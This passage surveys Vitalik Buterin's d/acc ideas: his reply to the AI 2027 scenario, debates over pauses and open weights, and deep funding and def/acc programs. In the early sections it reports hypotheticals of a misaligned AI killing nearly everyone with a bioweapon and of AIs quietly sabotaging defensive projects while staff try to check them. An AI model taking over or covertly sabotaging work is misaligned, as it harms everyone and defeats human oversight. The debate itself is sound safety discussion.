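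Buterin made his fullest case for the defenders in July 2025, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). AI 2027 is a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence but fails to align it, or make it pursue what its makers intend. In the darker ending, the American AI makes a deal with its Chinese rival that results in a single system, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. Buterin accepts most of this timeline for the sake of argument but disputes the ending.

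Buterin points out that in the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even aging by 2029, yet people remain as easy to infect as they are now. A civilization that can do this could also put sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps in its buildings. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install this equipment. Buterin doesn't promise a clean human victory, but he argues that extinction by plague is "far from the slam-dunk" the scenario makes it, provided that Consensus-1 does not already control every local police force and that people have AI loyal to them to help them resist manipulation.

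Kokotajlo (2025) answered the essay point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and conceded a good deal. He agreed that reality would be messier than his story, that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that building one aligned "hegemon" is not the only path. He also agreed that a friendly AI of similar strength could install the defenses in time. But he expected no such AI to exist, because by 2028 the leading company would have absorbed or crushed its rivals, and a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one would still need an aligned AI, though, and he thought alignment work would set a careful company back by more than three months.

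He also argued that a country could survive a first strike and still lose the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers but still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, added that the AIs would be designing the defensive technology, so a hostile coalition could make the crucial parts badly.

The researcher Tom Davidson thought this too pessimistic. He argued that rebuilding the physical world takes years even for a superintelligence, so an aligned AI six months behind might do fine. He suggested that staff who feared sabotage could ask human experts for their fifty best defensive projects and check whether the AI had left out a good one. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and nobody would agree on what the omission meant.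 He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defenses and when.

That is a fair challenge. Buterin is convincing about filters and lamps, but his argument depends on a capable AI that the attacker does not control, and he says too little about where it comes from. The dispute is about how concentrated AI will be. Davidson drew the natural conclusion that Buterin's view counts against merging the laboratories into one project.

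Buterin directly addressed the concentration of power in a December 2025 essay, "Balance of power". He argued that companies can now spread the use of a technology without spreading control over it, so the know-how that once leaked to competitors stays with the leader. He wanted governments and builders to spread that know-how, for instance by making products work with rivals' products, and he saw d/acc as a way to make a world with many powerful actors safe.

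### SURA and Plan C

In September 2026 an AI researcher named Jacob Coxon quit over the danger of the work. Earlier resignations like his had little effect, but *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) describes how, after this one, talk of human extinction spread far beyond the industry. More people began to argue that everyone should walk out.

Scott Alexander's post "Against SURA" argues against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position that companies, countries and employees should each stop working on AI, whatever they expect the others to do. Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition in full. Alexander's first choice is a pause that all governments agree on (Plan A), and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment seriously. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail,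 and that much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in the fallback, Plan C. Under Plan C, the careful companies build up a lead, use it to make their AI safe, and release it just before reckless rivals catch up. He objects to SURA because, if the careful people all quit, the reckless ones will be ahead when it matters.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and always works, and humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without one. The total chance of survival is then 55%. If mass resignations doubled the chance of a pause to 20% but lowered the chance of surviving without one to 40%, the total would fall to 52%. If they lowered it only to 45%, the total would rise to 56%. Alexander's argument therefore depends on how much the resignations damage Plan C. Mowshowitz grants that extreme forms of SURA could hurt Plan C, but expects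 reasonable ones, on balance, to help it.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. In a stronger version, a laboratory could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. This would keep the talent that Plan C needs. But Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really responded, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

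Buterin replied to Alexander on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He claims only "medium confidence" and bases his case on an idea from Alexander's earlier writing. Some weapons, such as honest debate, are asymmetric, meaning they work better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for people who are wrong. Buterin wants people to choose methods that would still make the world better if everyone used them, and he thinks Plan C fails this test. He argues that, apart from its careful tone, it amounts to the same plan as crude American triumphalism: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we must get there first.

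If several laboratories each believe they are the good guys, they race one another. A laboratory three months ahead can pause to work on safety for three months at most, and every rival following the same plan is trying to shrink that lead. Buterin had described an even worse case to 80,000 Hours, in which whoever first finds a "magic leap" uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. A laboratory that fears such a leap will hesitate to pause at all. If the plan works, a handful of people will control the most powerful technology in history.

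Alexander answered that he also prefers bargaining, and accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause. But he wrote that when bargaining fails, the next step should not be to make the better side surrender. He opposes war, for example, but would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace says the government should arrest both groups.

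Which comparison fits depends on whether rushing to build superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, no matter who does it. The war in Ukraine has no equivalent danger, because a Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine. Alexander's analogy is fair if alignment under Plan C has a decent chance of working, and Pace's is fair if alignment is close to hopeless. Buterin's objection about power holds in both cases, because a company could align its AI perfectly to itself. But a conscientious employee can't use his test of universal rules to predict what will happen to the laboratory after she leaves, which is what worries Alexander.

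### Open weights as the alternative

Buterin's own program would spread both the technology and defenses against it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists open access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight. He also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, across several jurisdictions so that none holds a complete copy. Each site could hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. This would slow the model, but any participant could stop it, much as any signer could stop the hardware.

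Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most contested item on the list. Buterin sympathizes with the Chinese laboratories that publish them, and has little patience with people who call those laboratories "distillation attackers" for training on the output of American models. Most of the large technology firms also backed an open letter against banning open weights in the summer of 2026. A passage quoted by Simon Willison argues that a few closed models create "single points of failure" whose faults outsiders can't detect. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open-weight models as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments.

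Anthropic responded that it had never advocated a ban, but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, because people might use them for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, calls this a ban in practice. The charge has some merit. If a closed model fails a misuse test, the company can add filters to its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a strict test could rule out nearly every powerful open model.

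But the danger of open weights is real, and it is the best argument against Buterin here. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They cannot recall it if it turns out to help people make pathogens. Defenders get the same model, which helps in software, where they can use it to find and fix flaws. It helps much less in biology, where defense requires physical work such as installing ventilation in a million schools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, draws a similar lesson from December's cryptographic discoveries, arguing that some consequences could have been terrifying if closed American models had not had a large lead.

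The best models available to the public are now only months ahead of open-weight models. The laboratories' unreleased models, which found the cryptographic weaknesses, are further ahead. Kokotajlo said he would feel more hopeful if rival companies stayed within three months of the frontier. If open-weight models come that close, they might supply the independent AI that Buterin's defenders need. But a shorter lag also gives defenders less time before attackers can download models as capable as today's best public ones.

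## Funding, programs and community

The defenses Buterin wants are often hard to make money from. A company usually profits by controlling something its customers need, such as a patent or a platform, and Buterin asks builders to give up that control. In *d/acc: one year later*, he concedes that this "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". Some companies make money from open-source work, but the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and anti-aging medicine are proprietary. He thinks this makes the public trust them less and shifts attention to which team wins.

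Much of the program therefore consists of public goods, which need funding. Buterin takes seriously the criticisms that governments have used public-goods funding to justify heavy-handed central planning, and that it tends to reward appealing ideas and well-connected people. Quadratic funding, which he helped develop, addresses the planning problem because no committee picks the winners. Instead, a matching pool tops up each project's donations so that its total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. If the pool is large enough, a project with 100 donations of $1 receives $10,000 in total, while a project with one donation of $100 receives only $100. However, projects have to campaign for donors, popular apps attract more money than the obscure code they run on, and one person can pose as 100 donors to get more matching funds.

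### How deep funding divides money

Deep funding is Buterin's newer attempt to solve these problems. Organizers draw a graph of which project depends on which. Jurors answer small questions about it, such as which of two projects is more valuable to Ethereum and by how much. Buterin prefers small questions because people answer large ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Anyone can submit an AI model that assigns every project in the graph a share of the funding, and the blend of models that best fits the jurors' answers sets the final shares.

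Suppose organizers have $30,000 for a wallet, a block explorer (a site for looking up transactions) and a code library. Jurors judge the wallet 1.6 times as valuable as the explorer, and the explorer 2.5 times as valuable as the library. Two models compete:

| | Wallet | Explorer | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Two thirds A, one third B | 53.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
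| Initial payment | $16,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| After the wallet pays its dependency | $12,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

Model A makes the differences too large and Model B makes them too small, but this blend matches both of the jurors' ratios. The last row uses the graph. Jurors also give the wallet an "originality" score of 75%, so it keeps three quarters of its money and the rest goes to the code it is built on. If the wallet is built only on the library, the library's total doubles, although few users have heard of it.

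Real answers never fit this neatly, so the software minimizes the error. Jurors could handle three projects without software, since they make only three pairs, but the 98 projects in a later round make 4,753 pairs and have thousands of dependencies.

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, describe a later version that replaces the contest with a prediction market. Builders in the contest had a reason to enter many models and hope one scored well. In the market, they bet their own money on each project's share, and the bets pay out according to what jurors later decide. Jurors need to check only some of the questions, but traders have to study them all because they don't know which ones will be checked.

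The market also makes cheating expensive. If a project bids the price of its own originality token up to $1 and jurors then score it at 80%, it loses 20 cents on every token it bought at that price. But traders earn money by predicting the jurors' scores, whether or not those scores reflect a project's value. Yeung and colleagues show that a perfectly informed trader would push the price to the project's true share plus the jurors' expected bias. They suggest hiding the jurors' identities, which helps only with biases that traders can't guess.

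### What the rounds found

Buterin put up $250,000 to start deep funding in late 2024. Of that, $170,000 was for projects and the rest was prize money for model builders, according to *AI and Autonomous Funding* by Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software.

*deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors and found some signal in their answers. When two jurors judged the same pair of general software dependencies, they picked the same winner 89% of the time. On Ethereum's core projects, which are closer in value, they agreed only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 63% figure is based on 60 pairs, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. Jurors who spent longer on a question did not seem to answer it better.

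Jurors were worse at saying how much better one project was than another. Allan Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the typical juror called the better project five times as valuable, while the ratios that best reconciled everyone's answers were typically only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other data, that answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the money, which the juror could not have foreseen.

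Niemerg built a new voting app, Verdict, which shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI's suggested answer. Jurors loved the summaries. The suggestions are harder to defend, because the jury exists to check the models. Niemerg based the suggestions on project scores by David Gasquez, who also builds models for these contests, and told the AI to depart from those scores less than 10% of the time. If jurors rely on the suggestions, a model resembling Gasquez's will appear to match human judgment.

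In a trial in late 2025, organizers used about 700 expert comparisons to divide money among 45 code repositories and to settle a market in which traders had staked over $10,000. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three a small loss, which the organizers consider a good result. The organizers lost about $6,000 of the $44,000 they had put in to keep the market liquid, and that money presumably paid for some of the profits.

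The next round will distribute $350,000, due to be paid after Gitcoin's following grant round. At the time of the organizers' update, traders had staked only about $1,500 on how to divide it. With so little money in the market, the starting prices, which came from the trial's winning model, largely decide the result. A committee of three also chooses which jurors' answers count. The organizers acknowledge that the committee "holds significant power", and deep funding was meant to remove this kind of central control.

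In a 2025 contest, builders had 36 hours to create models that forecast how Gitcoin would divide $1.5 million. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 entries had an error of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guessing. The winning models relied on factors such as past donations and online popularity, so the result shows that AI can forecast who will get money, but not that it can judge who deserves it. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that Buterin still thought the idea worth refining. Gasquez, in notes also titled *Deep Funding*, asks for hypotheses that could show the method is no better than simpler ones. He wonders, for instance, why organizers don't skip the market and pay projects directly from the jurors' comparisons.

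All these rounds funded software, mostly Ethereum software. The method suits software because code files record what each program depends on. Air filters and vaccines have no such record, though for d/acc they are the public goods that most need funding.

### Buterin's own money

Buterin's largest gifts came more than two years before the 2023 essay. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge share of the supply without his asking, and its price soared. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate* lists that gift as 13,292 ETH, Ethereum's currency. It also lists 1,050 ETH for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worth about $4 million at the same ETH price.

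Buterin divided the remaining SHIB between CryptoRelief, a Covid fund for India, and the Future of Life Institute. CryptoRelief spent part of its half on medical infrastructure in India and used another part to support Balvi, his fund for open-source work against Covid and later pandemics. Balvi predates the term d/acc, but it is the closest thing d/acc has to a funder of biological defense. Several of its grantees have built businesses on open-source work.

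Buterin expected the institute to raise $10 to $25 million from the other half of the coins, because so few people were buying them, but according to MEXC it raised roughly $500 million. The institute had shown him a broad plan covering AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, but later turned to cultural and political campaigning. In March 2026 Buterin publicly explained the gift and distanced himself from this change, although he supported some of the institute's recent work. He worried that biosafety rules backed by political force could end in a ban on open-source AI, and MEXC reports that he prefers open defensive technology such as secure hardware and pandemic detection.

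In January 2026 Buterin pledged about $43 million, by ForkLog's valuation, to that alternative, a full set of open, secure and verifiable software and hardware. It is the largest sum he has pledged to d/acc's aims since naming them, but less than a tenth of what the institute raised from his coins.

### def/acc: defense as a business

Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the London investor Entrepreneur First, thought that some defensive technology could pay for itself. He had led Britain's preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and wanted to know what the private sector could do next. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) recommends the essays by Buterin and Nielsen and describes two ways to handle a dangerous technology. Governments can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or builders can "strengthen the shield", which he calls "close to a free lunch".

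The program began in London in September 2024. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, and in return Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Half of that would buy 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.6 million. The other half would convert into shares later, on the best terms the company offered similar investors in the meantime. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in credits for its cloud service and became the cohort's exclusive cloud partner.

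That partnership would fit poorly with d/acc, but def/acc doesn't require decentralization. Clifford asks only that a company protect people from large threats, so a closed product sold to one government could qualify. His examples include missile defense.

The program's results are hard to judge. Clifford, who now leads international affairs at Anthropic, confirms that it ran in 2024. Prince and Josh say in *hacking away at p doom* that it created companies building defensive technologies, but neither they nor Clifford name any. Prince and Josh were interns at Entrepreneur First, where they organized a 12-hour AI security hackathon whose entries had to be able to attract venture capital. They argue that startups can grow faster than projects that rely on donations. This approach works for a company that sells security software to banks, but it does little for public goods such as clean air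 in schools or a free vaccine recipe.

The essay deserves some credit for def/acc, since Clifford took the idea from it and recruited founders to pursue it. But Entrepreneur First was already creating startups, and some of those founders might have built similar companies anyway.

### The gatherings and the label

The d/acc community began in spring 2023, before the idea had a name. Buterin helped bring roughly 200 people to Montenegro for Zuzalu, a two-month temporary village where they discussed cryptography, longevity and AI. Zuzalu inspired many offshoots, including Edge City, which has held similar villages in Thailand and Argentina.

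Buterin and three others organized the first large event under the d/acc name, *d/acc Discovery Day*, held in Bangkok on November 14, 2024, during Devcon, Ethereum's main conference. The speakers included the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, and the announced program also listed Jay Baxter of Community Notes and Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, which develops decentralized data storage. Buterin was most pleased that people from distant fields seemed to enjoy each other's work.

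In November 2025, 25 people spent ten days at a d/acc residency in Edge City's village in Patagonia. Its organizers proposed following it with a *D/acc Community Hub* in Buenos Aires. A d/acc Research Group invites people to strengthen the philosophy by critiquing it. These meetings and discussions are the essay's clearest effects.

Much of what people now call d/acc predates Buterin's essay, including Community Notes, air filtration and zero-knowledge proofs. The founder of VitaDAO, which had been funding longevity research since 2021, gave a Devcon talk on decentralized AI. Gitcoin's *d/acc Market Map* deliberately catalogs systems already in use. Such a map helps donors find work worth supporting, but the number of entries doesn't measure Buterin's influence.

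Some people who call themselves d/acc work on "OFFENSE", and some organizations define the term loosely. human.tech's *Building the Future in the Andes* (2025) describes d/acc as "defensive, decentralized, or differential acceleration". With "or" in place of "and", a project needs only one of the three qualities. human.tech also markets its own digital identity and payment tools as "Purpose Built for d/acc". Nobody owns the term, so nobody can stop a company from using it this way. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) want people to vet which projects actually reduce harm before giving money to those that use the label.

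### Approval against incentives

Even with careful vetting, d/acc would depend on social approval. Its followers have to build only what passes the test, admire others who do the same, and pass that admiration on to people who never read the essay. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries this way, but such cases are rare. A founder who can earn far more from a closed or offensive product has a strong reason to seek approval elsewhere. If founders do that, incentives would be a safer way than culture to sustain d/acc into the next generation.

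Public-goods funding is a partial answer, because it pays people for work that d/acc's supporters could otherwise only encourage. But most of the money so far has come from Buterin, whose wealth depends heavily on the price of ETH. Grants also don't make reckless work less profitable. Liability would, without relying on donors.

Deep funding struggled to find enough willing jurors. Buterin shared the launch of the Verdict app with his followers, and many people visited it, but only about 20 jurors finished the process. Most of the data came from people the organizers knew and had asked personally. Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main obstacle and that no interface could fix it. He recommends that each project supply at least one evaluator before it can receive money. These evaluators would know the code well but would also have a stake in the result.
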